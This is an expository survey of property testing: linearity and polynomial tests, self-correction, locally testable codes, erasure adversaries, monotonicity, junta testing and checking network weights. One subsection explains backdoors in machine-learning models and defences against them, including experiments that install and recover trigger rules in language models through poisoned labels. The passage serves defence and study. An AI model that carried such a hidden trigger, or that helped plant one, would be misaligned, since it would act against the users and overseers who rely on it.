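If the alarm fails to go off on a fifth of the inputs that should trigger it, it differs from the intended rule on only about one in five million inputs, but its relative distance from that rule is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

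Random queries would almost never find an input where such a function equals 1, so the tester can also request uniformly random inputs where f equals 1. It still needs queries, because every input that sets off the faulty alarm satisfies all 20 conditions, and only queries can directly show which inputs the alarm misses. Uniform samples may be hard to obtain in practice. A log of past alarms, for example, contains common inputs more often than rare ones.

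Any relative-error tester can serve as an ordinary tester with at most about 1/epsilon times as many queries. But some artificial properties that take a constant number of queries in the ordinary model take exponentially many with relative error. Many natural properties still need few queries with relative error. For example, *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025) gives a tester for conjunctions that has one-sided error and makes O(1/epsilon) queries, regardless of n.

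*DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) extends this to functions that return 1 if at least one of up to s conjunctions holds, as in a fraud filter with s suspicious patterns. The tester uses a number of queries polynomial in s and 1/epsilon and independent of n, whereas the earlier method needed n^(O(log(s/epsilon))). It first separates the inputs where f equals 1 into at most s clusters of similar patterns. For each cluster, it finds the smallest number of conjunctions that fits, and it accepts if these numbers add up to at most s. The theorem does not specify the degree of the polynomial, so it gives no estimate of how many queries a particular filter would need.

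Halfspaces are an exception among the natural properties. An ordinary tester for them needs a number of queries that depends only on epsilon, but *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves that a relative-error tester needs at least about log n queries when the inputs are bits. For real-valued inputs with a Gaussian distribution, *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on n if the tester already has an accurate estimate of p, the probability that f equals 1. The tester then needs O(epsilon^(−14)·log^13(1/p)) queries. At epsilon = 0.1, the first factor alone is 10^14, so the result bounds how the number of queries grows but does not yet provide a usable tester.

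## Testing whether a function is linear or a low-degree polynomial

Unlike testing whether a list is sorted, testing whether a function is linear does not take more queries as the object grows, even though a function of n input bits has a table of 2^n answers.

We add two strings of n bits position by position with 1 + 1 = 0, so 0110 + 1100 = 1010. A function f that takes such a string and returns one bit is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Each linear function is the parity of the bits in some set S of input positions, meaning that it returns 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are 2^n such sets, so there are 2^n linear functions.

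### The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test

The test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed for checking programs works as follows:

1. Pick two strings x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, y and x + y.
3. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).
4. Otherwise start again with new strings, and accept after a set number of rounds.

The test is non-adaptive, and it has one-sided error because a linear function always passes.

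Some equations that all linear functions satisfy make poor tests. Rubinfeld and Shapira give an example with whole numbers modulo q, where a linear function also satisfies f(x + 1) − f(x) = f(1) for every x. Let q be a million and let f(x) be the remainder when x is divided by 1,000. This function satisfies the equation for 99.9% of values of x, but it is at distance 99.9% from linear. A test that only compares neighbours will rarely find a violation, as with the sorted list whose halves were swapped.

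### Why a function far from linear fails

If f is epsilon-far from linear, each round rejects with probability at least epsilon. The proof in Raskhodnikova's lectures uses Fourier analysis, which here means measuring how closely f matches each parity.

We first replace the answer 0 by +1 and the answer 1 by −1. Let F and χ_S be the ±1 versions of f and of the parity of the set S, respectively. Adding bits becomes multiplying signs, so a round passes exactly when F(x)·F(y)·F(x + y) = 1.

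The Fourier coefficient c(S) is the average of F(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs x. Inputs where f agrees with the parity of S contribute +1 and the others contribute −1, so

c(S) = 1 − 2·(distance from f to the parity of S).

If f is epsilon-far from linear, every coefficient is therefore below 1 − 2·epsilon.

The proof needs two facts about these coefficients. The first is that F is the sum of c(S)·χ_S over all sets S. This holds because the 2^n parities are perpendicular to each other. If S and T are different sets, the product χ_S·χ_T is the parity of the positions that lie in only one of them, so it equals +1 on exactly half the inputs and averages to 0. The second fact, Parseval's equality, is that the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. When F(x)² is expanded using the sum, the cross terms average to 0 and only the squares of the coefficients remain. These add up to 1 because F(x)²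 is always 1.

Since the product of the three signs is 1 when a round passes and −1 when it fails,

Pr[pass] = 1/2 + 1/2 · average of F(x)·F(y)·F(x + y).

Now write each of the three factors as a sum over parities. This gives one term for every choice of three sets S, T and U, equal to c(S)·c(T)·c(U) times the average of χ_S(x)·χ_T(y)·χ_U(x + y). Because χ_U(x + y) = χ_U(x)·χ_U(y) and x and y are independent, that average is the average of χ_S·χ_U times the average of χ_T·χ_U. It is 1 if the three sets are the same and 0 otherwise. Only the cubes c(S)³ remain, and their sum is at most the largest coefficient times the sum of the squares. The sum of the squares is 1, so the sum of the cubes is below 1 − 2·epsilon, and

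Pr[pass] < 1/2 + 1/2·(1 − 2·epsilon) = 1 − epsilon.

At epsilon = 1%, 110 rounds reject a far function with probability at least 2/3, and 299 rounds do so with probability 95%. Each round makes three queries, so the totals are 330 and 897 queries. These totals are the same for a function of 20 bits, whose table has about a million entries, and for one of 300 bits, whose table has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

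A sharper bound reduces these numbers by almost two thirds. Rubinfeld and Shapira report that if a share d of all checks fails, and d is below 2/9, the function's distance from linear is at most the smaller solution of 3z − 6z² = d. A function more than 1% from linear therefore fails at least 2.94% of checks, roughly because any of the three queries can land on a wrong entry. At that rate, 101 rounds, or 303 queries, are enough for 95% confidence. An auditor who already knew the right answers would need 299 queries to detect a 1% error rate, so not knowing which of the 2^n linear functions f should match adds only four queries.

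The sharper bound also holds for other kinds of addition, such as addition modulo q, but the limit of 2/9 is necessary there. When q is a multiple of 3, let f(x) be 0, 1 or −1 according to whether x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. This function fails only 2/9 of the checks but is at distance 2/3 from linear.

### Correcting wrong answers

Suppose f has passed the test and differs from a linear function g on 1% of inputs. A user who needs g(x) for a particular x can't rely on f(x), because x may be one of those inputs. The user can instead pick a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r). If f agrees with g at both x + r and r, the result is g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x).

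Each of x + r and r is uniformly random on its own, so each query has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong entry, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2% for every x. Taking the majority result over several independent choices of r reduces this 2% bound to about 0.12% with three choices, under 0.01% with five and less than one in two million with nine. In general, the error probability for a single r is at most twice the distance, so taking the majority works whenever the distance is below 1/4. Only one linear function can be that close, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs.

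Self-correction turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very probably right on each input. It also gives a proof that the linearity test works without using Fourier analysis. Let g(x) now be the most common value of f(x + r) − f(r) over all r. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the checks involving x fail, so the share of inputs where f and g differ is at most twice the share of checks that fail. Rubinfeld and Shapira compare the values of f(x + r) − f(r) for different r to show that g is also exactly linear when the share of failed checks is below 2/9.

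### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with chosen inputs. The model can be accurate on almost all other inputs, and some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses self-correction to weaken backdoors without detecting them. The method finds the right answer for a suspicious input by querying the model on random inputs, which are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Randomized smoothing, an established defence against slightly altered inputs, queries only points near the suspicious one, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at all of those points without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

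The method relies on three conditions. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a random sample. The inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in all the main results. The correct answers must nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The attacker may choose the model but not the correct answers.

When inputs are real numbers, computing f(x + r) − f(r) no longer works, because x + r may lie outside the range of possible inputs and its distribution depends on x, which the attacker chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a line through x and estimate the value at x by extending the straight line through the model's answers at those points. They choose the pair so that each point, taken separately, is uniformly distributed over all inputs. Picking the second point uniformly along the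 line would not achieve this, because almost all the volume of a ball with many dimensions is near its surface. They repeat the procedure and take the median of the estimates, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. With n input features, the model's answers on most inputs must be about 20n times as accurate as the corrected answer needs to be, or about 2,000 times with 100 features. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no new labelled data. Learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

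For a polynomial of degree d, the method fits a curve through d + 1 points on the line, and the magnification is on the order of (nd²)^d. With n = 100 features and d = 3, this is 729 million before constant factors. Some such growth is unavoidable, because two polynomials can be nearly equal on almost the whole ball and still differ by 1 at its centre.

For inputs made of bits, Goldwasser and colleagues can replace the attacker's entire model. They assume that every nonzero Fourier coefficient of the correct rule is large, which holds for shallow decision trees. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin queries the model to find the large coefficients, and it finds the ones that matter if the model is accurate enough. The defender then estimates their values from fresh, correctly labelled examples, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no influence on the result. For trees of depth log n,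 the method requires the original model to be wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs.

These conditions are much stricter than anything known to hold for photographs or ordinary text. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the approach extends to rules that are common in real data.

Later work on a related problem tries to recover the trigger rule itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. Training then amounts to learning the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many of these examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, a rule based on one secret position could be installed and recovered, but a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither installed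 nor recovered. The defender must first obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, and the result doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly.

### Polynomials of low degree

The linearity test extends to polynomials in several variables. Let the inputs and outputs be whole numbers modulo a prime q. These form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so x²y + 3z has degree 3.

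On a line of points x, x + h, x + 2h and so on, a polynomial of degree d becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, the number of steps along the line. Any d + 1 of its values determine all the others. Rubinfeld and Sudan's test uses the next value as a check:

1. Pick a random point x and a random direction h.
2. Query f at the d + 2 points x, x + h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Reject if no polynomial of degree at most d in one variable fits all d + 2 answers.
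4. Otherwise repeat with a new line, and accept after a set number of lines.

A function of six variables modulo 101 has a table of about 1.06 trillion entries, but testing one line for degree 10 takes only 12 queries. If the table differs from the nearest polynomial of degree at most 10 in 1% of its entries, at least 10.6% of lines have exactly one wrong entry among the 12 queried, and all of those lines fail. It is harder to show that functions much farther from every such polynomial also fail often enough. The number of lines required depends on the degree d and the distance parameter epsilon, but not on the number of variables.

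The field must have at least d + 2 elements, since otherwise a line has too few points. This is sufficient when the field's size q is prime, but q can also be a power of a prime p. *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary* (Kelman, Meir and Zheng, 2026) gives a formula for how large a region a test must examine, which implies that lines are enough only if q − q/p is at least d + 1. For example, in the field with four elements, t⁴ always equals t. The polynomial x²y² has degree 4, but its degree on every line is at most 2, so no test on lines can distinguish it from a quadratic.

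When the variables are bits, a line has only two points, so a test has to look at larger regions. The standard test picks d + 1 random points and queries the function at the sum of every subset of them, which takes up to 2^(d+1) queries per round. For degree 10, this is up to 2,048 queries, compared with 12 on a line in a large prime field. Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023), in *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, report that testing takes on the order of 1/epsilon + 2^d queries in total and that this is optimal up to a constant factor.

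Polynomials also allow self-correction, which means recovering the right value at a point x when the function differs from a polynomial of degree d at a small fraction of points. The user queries the function at d + 1 other points on a random line through x, fits a polynomial of degree at most d to the results, and calculates its value at x. The chance of a wrong answer is at most d + 1 times the fraction of points where the function is wrong. For degree 10 and a fraction of 1%, this is 11%, and a majority vote over several random lines reduces it further.

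Self-correction can also be part of a tester. Over the real numbers, where there is no uniform distribution, an earlier tester drew about 1/epsilon inputs from an unknown distribution and compared f with its corrected value at each one. It spent about log(1/epsilon) queries on each correction so that all of them were probably right. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) observes that the tester needs only one reliable correction at an input where f is wrong. A constant number of queries per input is therefore enough, for a total of O(1/epsilon). The same change gives a tester for polynomials of degree d that makes O(d⁵ + d²/epsilon) queries.

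### Codes that a few queries can check

These testers can also check stored data that has been suitably encoded. An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer string, called a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many places. A code is locally testable if a tester that reads only a few places in a string can distinguish codewords from strings that are far from every codeword.

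The Hadamard code, a simple example, treats an n-bit message as a set S of positions and encodes it as a table giving the parity of the bits in S for every n-bit input. Changing one bit of the message changes half of the codeword. Random checks of an unencoded file almost never find a single changed bit, but after encoding, comparing ten random entries with a trusted codeword misses the change less than 0.1% of the time.

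The linearity test checks whether the string is close to some codeword, without needing a trusted copy. If only a few entries have changed since encoding, self-correction recovers the original values. An attacker would have to change half of the string to make it a valid encoding of a different message. Passing the test doesn't show that the message is true or even the intended one, because a false message has a valid encoding too.

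The Hadamard code turns a message of 20 bits into a codeword of more than a million bits. Reed–Muller codes, which are based on low-degree polynomials, can have much shorter codewords. Researchers compare codes by their rate (the length of the message divided by that of the codeword), their distance (the smallest fraction of places in which two codewords differ) and the number of queries a tester needs. For a long time, even the best locally testable codes with a constant number of queries had codewords that grew slightly faster than the message.

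In November 2021, Irit Dinur, Shai Evra, Ron Livne, Alexander Lubotzky and Shahar Mozes, and separately Pavel Panteleev and Gleb Kalachev, announced codes in which all three quantities are constant. For messages of any length, the codeword is longer than the message by a fixed factor, any two codewords differ in at least a fixed fraction of places, and the tester makes a fixed number of queries. Such local tests are also used to build probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few places.

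### When entries change during the test

So far the object has stayed fixed while the tester reads it. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021), in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*, study an adversary who can erase t entries after answering each query. One of their examples is a fraud suspect who must hand over each record investigators request but can then destroy related ones. The adversary knows the algorithm and all past queries, but not the tester's future random choices.

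The three-query linearity test fails against this adversary even at t = 1, because the adversary can erase the entry at x + y once the tester has queried x and y. The tester can instead query a reserve of random points and then the sum of a random subset of them. The adversary can't predict the subset, and there are too many possible sums to erase. The subset must contain an even number of points, because the function that returns the opposite of its first input bit is at distance 1/2 from linear but passes every check on a sum of an odd number of points.

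Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that testing larger sums also detects errors more often. When the test sums k points instead of two, the cubes of the coefficients in the Fourier proof become (k + 1)th powers. For even k, a round then rejects with probability at least (1 − (1 − 2·epsilon)^(k−1))/2. At epsilon = 1%, this lower bound is 1% for two points and about 17% for 22.

For epsilon = 1% and an adversary who erases 1,000 entries after each query, the algorithm queries 44 random points and then the sum of a random 22 of them. Repeating this 12 times takes 540 queries and gives a two-thirds chance of rejecting a far function, if the function has enough input bits. The adversary can erase at most 540,000 entries during those queries, but there are about 2.1 trillion ways to choose each set of 22 points.

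In general, the tester makes on the order of 1/epsilon + log t queries. Kalemaj and colleagues prove that any tester needs more than log2(t) queries, because with fewer the adversary can erase every sum of the points queried so far. The tester then gets values only at unrelated points, where a random linear function looks the same as a completely random one.

The method also works if the adversary alters entries instead of erasing them. The tester is unlikely to read an altered entry, so it usually sees the original function's values. But it no longer has one-sided error, because an altered entry can make it reject a linear function.

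For very large t, Arora and colleagues use only random samples. About n samples are enough to find a linear function that f could match, and about 1/epsilon more are enough to check whether it does. Testing becomes impossible once t exceeds 20·epsilon²·2^n, because a tester needs about 1/epsilon queries, and in that time the adversary can change an epsilon fraction of the table, which is enough to hide the difference between a linear function and one far from linear.

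Polynomials of higher degree take more queries because the standard tests for them follow a more predictable pattern. Kelman and colleagues pick a random subspace (a set of points closed under addition and scaling) and query random points inside it. The subspace is large enough that the adversary can't erase much of it, but its size doesn't depend on the number of variables. For a fixed field and fixed epsilon, the tester makes (log t/d)^d queries, up to a constant factor inside the brackets. Earlier testers needed about (log t)^(3d) or more. A lower bound of the same form shows that this dependence on t is the best possible when the field and degree are fixed.

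Sortedness, by contrast, cannot be tested even if the adversary erases only one entry per query. Kalemaj and colleagues prove this by dividing the list into pairs of neighbouring entries and filling each pair independently in one of two ways. The table shows the probabilities for the first pair, which would normally hold 1 and 2. Later pairs use 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on.

| Entries in the pair | Sorted list | Unsorted list |
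|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

When the tester reads one entry of a pair, the adversary erases the other. In both kinds of list, the first entry of each pair is 1 with probability 2/3 and the second is 1 with probability 1/3. The tester therefore can't tell the lists apart however many queries it makes, although the unsorted list is on average at distance 1/6 from sorted. Each wrong entry in the unsorted list conflicts with only one other entry, which the adversary can erase immediately. But in a function far from linear, the errors show up in a very large number of different sums.

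Kelman, Linder and Raskhodnikova (2024), in *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing*, show that an even simpler property is untestable, namely that the second half of a string repeats the first. Whenever the tester reads an entry, the adversary erases its copy. But they also prove that if a property is testable without an adversary, repeating each string enough times makes it testable with one, as long as the adversary doesn't erase too many entries per query.

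A sortedness tester can succeed if the adversary acts less often. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that when the adversary can save up erasures for later, sortedness is testable if t, the number of erasures per query, is below a constant times epsilon, and untestable if t is above a larger constant times epsilon. At epsilon = 1%, the limit is about one erasure per hundred queries. Requesting two entries at once removes most of the difficulty, because the adversary can't erase the second after seeing the first. For a fixed epsilon, the number of erasures the tester can then tolerate between requests is nearly proportional to the length of the list, and the tester still needs only O(log(epsilon·n)/epsilon) queries.

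## Testing monotonicity and dependence on few variables

Testing monotonicity takes more queries as the number of input bits n grows, unlike testing linearity, which takes no more queries for a function of 300 bits than for one of 20. Suppose a lender decides on loans from 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they paid last year's bills on time, where 1 is always the better answer. The lender's rule is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection.

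### Comparing inputs that differ in one bit

The simplest method is the edge tester, which Chen, Waingarten and Xie (2017) describe in *Beyond Talagrand Functions* and credit to Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron:

1. Pick an input x and a bit position i uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x and at the input that differs from x only in bit i.
3. Reject if the output is 1 when bit i is 0, but 0 when bit i is 1.
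4. Otherwise start again, and accept after a set number of rounds.

If f is epsilon-far from monotone, each round rejects with probability at least epsilon/n. We can make f monotone by going through the n bits one at a time and, for each bit, swapping the two outputs of every pair that violates monotonicity in that bit. This works because swapping for one bit never increases the number of violating pairs for another. If f had V violating pairs at the start, the swaps changed at most 2V outputs. Since f is epsilon-far from monotone, 2V exceeds epsilon·2^n. There are n·2^(n−1) pairs in total, so more than an epsilon/n fraction of them violate monotonicity.

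For the lender's 100 facts and epsilon = 1%, at least one pair in 10,000 exposes a bad rule, so checking 29,956 random pairs gives at least a 95% chance of catching one. This guarantee weights all 2^100 possible records equally, even though most of them match no real applicant. A distribution-free guarantee, which would hold however real applicants are distributed, would take exponentially many queries.

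The edge tester can be this slow. Suppose a lender approves only people who fail the first check, so f(x) = 1 − x1. This function is at distance 1/2 from monotone, but a pair violates monotonicity only if its two inputs differ in the first bit, which happens with probability 1/n.

### Taking longer steps

A tester can find a violation of monotonicity in 1 − x1 faster by changing many bits at once. The path tester in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) picks a random input x and a random power of 2 up to about √n, then switches that many randomly chosen zeros of x to 1. It rejects if the output falls from 1 to 0.

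The table gives the chance that one pair exposes each of three functions with 10,000 input bits, all of them far from monotone.

| Function | One bit | 64 bits | Random step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 | 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.18% |
| parity of all the bits | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| 1 if fewer than half the bits are 1 | 0.8% | 40% | 13% |

Long steps never reveal that parity isn't monotone, because they switch an even number of bits, which leaves parity unchanged. The best step length depends on the function, so the tester picks one at random. Steps much longer than √n would be of little use. In most inputs, the number of ones is within √n of n/2, and a much longer step usually leaves this range. A function can be far from monotone even if it never violates monotonicity outside the range.

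To show that the path tester works for every function, Khot and colleagues prove an isoperimetric inequality, which is a lower bound on the size of a region's boundary. In the plane, for example, a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Here the region is the set of inputs where f equals 1, and only violating pairs count as boundary. Let v(x) be the number of violating pairs in which x is the lower input, the one with a 0 where the two differ. Then the average of √v(x) over all inputs is at least about epsilon, ignoring logarithmic factors.

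For 1 − x1, half of all inputs have v(x) = 1 and the rest have 0, so the average of √v(x) is 0.5. For the last function in the table, only 0.8% of inputs have any violating pairs above them, but each of these has about 5,000, and the average is 0.56. The inequality allows violating pairs to be spread thinly over many inputs or concentrated on a few, but if only a few inputs have them, each must have many. Roughly, if a fraction σ of inputs have d violating pairs each, then for some step length the test finds a violation with probability about σ²d/√n. By the inequality, σ√d is at least about epsilon, so this probability is at least about epsilon²/√n.

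Similar inequalities about ordinary boundaries, which count every pair whose outputs differ, use the variance of f instead of epsilon. *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) calls it a big mystery why distance from monotone replaces the variance.

The path tester needs about √n/epsilon² queries and the edge tester about n/epsilon, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 bits and epsilon = 10%, that is 10,000 queries for the path tester and 100,000 for the edge tester. The two are equal at epsilon = 1%, and the edge tester needs fewer queries when epsilon is smaller.

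### Why about √n queries are necessary

Non-adaptive testers need about √n queries, but for several years no one had ruled out an adaptive tester that needed only about n^(1/3). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, nearly closed this gap by proving that, for every c above 0, even an adaptive tester with two-sided error needs on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries at some fixed distance that depends on c. The paper won a Best Paper Award at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science (Columbia University, *The Theory Group Wins Big at STOC 2026*, 2026).

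Their proof constructs two random families of functions, one monotone and one usually far from monotone, that an algorithm making too few queries cannot tell apart. By a general result called Yao's principle, this implies a lower bound on the number of queries. The construction extends earlier ones based on random functions that Michel Talagrand studied.

The simplest version draws 2^√n random lists of √n variables. Each list defines a region, the set of inputs that have a 1 for every variable on that list but not for every variable on any other list. Each region also has a secret variable s. Within the region, f returns x_s in the monotone family and 1 − x_s in the other. To distinguish the families, an algorithm must query two inputs in one region that differ in its secret variable. Starting from one input in the region, it can't switch many more than √n ones to 0, because it would probably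 switch a variable on the list and leave the region. It can't switch many more than √n zeros to 1 either, because functions in both families return 1 on inputs with too many ones. The algorithm therefore seems able to test only about √n of the n variables with each query, which suggests that √n queries are necessary.

But the algorithm can take a shortcut by first using n^(1/4) queries to find about n^(3/4) variables that are not on the list. It can then switch n^(3/4) zeros to 1 in a single query and restore the balance by switching off variables it knows are safe. About n^(1/4) of these queries are enough. Chen, Waingarten and Xie made this harder by dividing each region again, using lists whose variables must all be 0. This limits switches in both directions and raises the lower bound to about n^(1/3). Adding a third level in the same way did not improve the bound, because an algorithm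 could try the same variables in many regions until it hit the secret variable of one of them.

The new multilevel Talagrand functions use the same secret variable, x_s, in every region. Each region returns a random constant, 0 or 1, in the monotone family, and either x_s or 1 − x_s at random in the other family. Trying the same variables in another region now reveals nothing new, so the algorithm has to try a sizeable share of all n variables. With 2L levels of lists, this takes about n^(1/2 − 1/(4L+2)) queries, which is n^(1/3) for two levels, n^0.4 for four and n^0.48 for 24.

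Each extra level also brings the functions in the second family closer to monotone. The theorem therefore did not settle whether n^0.49 queries are enough at a fixed distance such as 0.1%. Minzer (2025), in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, ruled this out by turning any function f into a larger one that is monotone if f is, and a fixed distance from monotone if f is even slightly far from it. The larger function applies f to many separate inputs, divides the answers into groups, and returns 1 if at least one group consists entirely of ones. Often exactly one group does, and then a single violation of monotonicity in that group switches the output to 0. If the group size is proportional to 1/epsilon, the group usually contains such a violation.

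These results mean that a tester gains almost nothing by choosing queries based on earlier answers. The path tester can send all its queries at once and is still close to the best possible.

### When the right direction is unknown

The lender may not know which answer to a question should help an applicant. Owning a car might reasonably count for or against people, but it shouldn't help some and harm others. A function is unate if, for each input bit, switching that bit from 0 to 1 either never lowers the output or never raises it.

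A single pair of inputs can prove that a function is not monotone. Disproving unateness takes two pairs that differ only in the same bit, where changing that bit from 0 to 1 raises the output in one pair and lowers it in the other. *Optimal Unateness Testers for Real-Valued Functions* (2017) gives a simple adaptive way to find them. For each bit, the tester queries one random pair that differs only in that bit. If the output changes, it draws more pairs for that bit until the output changes again, and rejects if the two changes have opposite directions. Suppose the output changes in a fraction p of the pairs for some bit. The tester then draws more pairs with probability p and needs 1/p of them on average, so this step adds one pair per bit on average, whatever p is. A non-adaptive tester can't save queries this way because it must choose all its pairs before any outputs show which bits matter.

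For functions that return one bit, adaptivity helps even more. Chen, Waingarten and Xie prove that every tester needs at least about n^(2/3) queries, and that non-adaptive testers with one-sided error need nearly n. *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally* (2019) gives an adaptive tester that uses about n^(2/3)/epsilon². Unateness is therefore harder to test than monotonicity, for which about √n queries are enough. With 10,000 bits, n^(2/3) is about 460 and √n is 100.

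A related problem arises in auctions, where bidders may have reason to misstate what an item is worth to them if raising a bid can make them lose. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) proves that checking for this takes on the order of n/epsilon queries with n bidders, even for adaptive testers with two-sided error. Longer steps don't provide direct evidence here, because a change in someone else's bid can legitimately change who wins.

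### Counting the variables that matter

A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n variables. Some learning methods first pick out a few relevant features and ignore the rest, which fails if the function they are trying to learn depends on many. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, therefore suggests testing for this first. The tester works as follows:

1. Divide the variables at random into a fixed number of blocks, all of which start out active.
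2. Pick a random input x, and make a second input y by drawing new values for every variable in the active blocks.
3. Query f at x and y. If the answers are the same, go back to step 2.
4. If they differ, find a block responsible by binary search. Query a mixture that takes half of the active blocks from y and everything else from x, continue with the half where the answer changes, and repeat until one block is left.
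5. Make that block inactive. Reject if this is the (k+1)th block found, and otherwise go back to step 2.
6. Accept after 12(k + 1)/epsilon rounds.

Every block the search finds contains a relevant variable. A k-junta has at most k such blocks, so it always passes. If f is epsilon-far from every k-junta, then for any choice of k variables, drawing new values for all the others changes the output with probability at least epsilon. Otherwise, returning the most common output for each setting of those k variables would give a k-junta at distance less than epsilon from f. Blais proves that with enough blocks, this probability is usually at least epsilon/2 even when the tester sets aside whole blocks instead of single variables. The tester therefore needs at most 2(k + 1)/epsilon rounds on average to find k + 1 blocks, and running six times as many rounds keeps the total error probability below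 1/3. The number of queries is O(k/epsilon + k log k), regardless of n.

Suppose a company says that its classifier, which receives 10,000 yes-or-no features, uses at most five of them. We test this claim with epsilon = 1%. Blais's proof uses 10^20·k^9/epsilon^5 blocks, which is about 2 × 10^36 here, so we can give every feature its own block. If the classifier is far from every 5-junta, each round then finds a new feature with probability at least 1%, and about 1,050 rounds find six features with 95% confidence. Those rounds take 2,100 queries and the six searches take at most 14 each, about 2,200 in total. With a million features, the six searches together would take up to 36 more queries. The number of queries stops growing only when there are more features than blocks, which will never happen in practice.

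If the tester rejects, it can provide six pairs of inputs as proof. The inputs in each pair differ in one feature, and the classifier gives them different answers. If the tester accepts, the classifier may still use thousands of features, as long as some five-feature rule gives the same answer on about 99% of inputs.

Blais's analysis allows any distribution in which the features are independent, but real features are often correlated. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/epsilon) Queries for epsilon Below an n-Independent Threshold*, report that adaptive testers can handle any unknown distribution with about (k log k)/epsilon queries, up to logarithmic factors in 1/epsilon. When the distribution is unknown, non-adaptive testers need a number of queries exponential in k. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) prove in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta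 testing* that non-adaptive testers need about k^(3/2)/epsilon queries even under the uniform distribution.

Mert Sağlam proved that every junta tester needs on the order of k log k queries, so for fixed epsilon Blais's bound is optimal up to a constant factor. For very small epsilon, Bshouty and Haddad improve it to O(k·2^k + 1/epsilon). Their tester finds the relevant blocks and then checks that f depends on only one variable in each. This check uses about 1/epsilon inputs and needs the values of the k relevant variables in each input, which normally take queries to work out because the tester doesn't know where those variables are. To save queries, the tester works out the values for only about log(1/epsilon) random inputs and checks f on all possible sums of those inputs. It can get the relevant variables' values in each sum by adding the values it already has, without further queries.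 Accepting functions that are merely close to a k-junta is much harder, and all known testers for it need far more queries.

### Reading a network's weights

Someone who has a copy of a neural network can also inspect its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies testers that query individual weights instead of outputs. The basic network takes n bits and has one layer of m hidden nodes. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. The network returns 1 if a weighted sum of the hidden values is positive and 0 otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1.

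Distance now has two parameters. A network is (epsilon, delta)-close to computing a function if changing at most an epsilon fraction of the weights in each layer can make it agree with that function on all but a delta fraction of inputs. Otherwise it is (epsilon, delta)-far.

The main example is the function that always returns 0. Deciding exactly whether a network computes it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. The tester samples some input nodes and hidden nodes, reads only the weights that connect them to each other and to the output, and checks whether this small network returns 0 on every possible input. It slightly raises the threshold for returning 1 to allow for sampling error. For a fixed error probability, the number of weights it reads is proportional to log²(1/epsilon)/epsilon^6, regardless of the size of the network.

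The tester works because any network far from those that always return 0 must have an input where its final sum is large, on the order of epsilon·n·m. Otherwise, changing a few weights would make it always return 0. The sum is large enough to show up in the small sampled network too. If the full network always returns 0, it also returns 0 on inputs that are 0 outside the sampled nodes, which keeps the sums in the sampled network low.

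The usual way to check a network is to run it on random inputs, which can take exponentially many attempts. Consider a network with 1,000 inputs that returns 1 only if the first half of the input has more than twice as many ones as the second half. In one such network, half of the hidden nodes add up the first 500 bits and subtract the others. The rest add up all 1,000 bits with weight 1/3, and the output node subtracts their values from those of the first group. Fewer than one random input in 10^22 makes this network return 1. But if the first 500 bits are all 1 and the others are all 0, the output node's sum is so large that changing 5% of the weights in each layer can't bring it down to 0.

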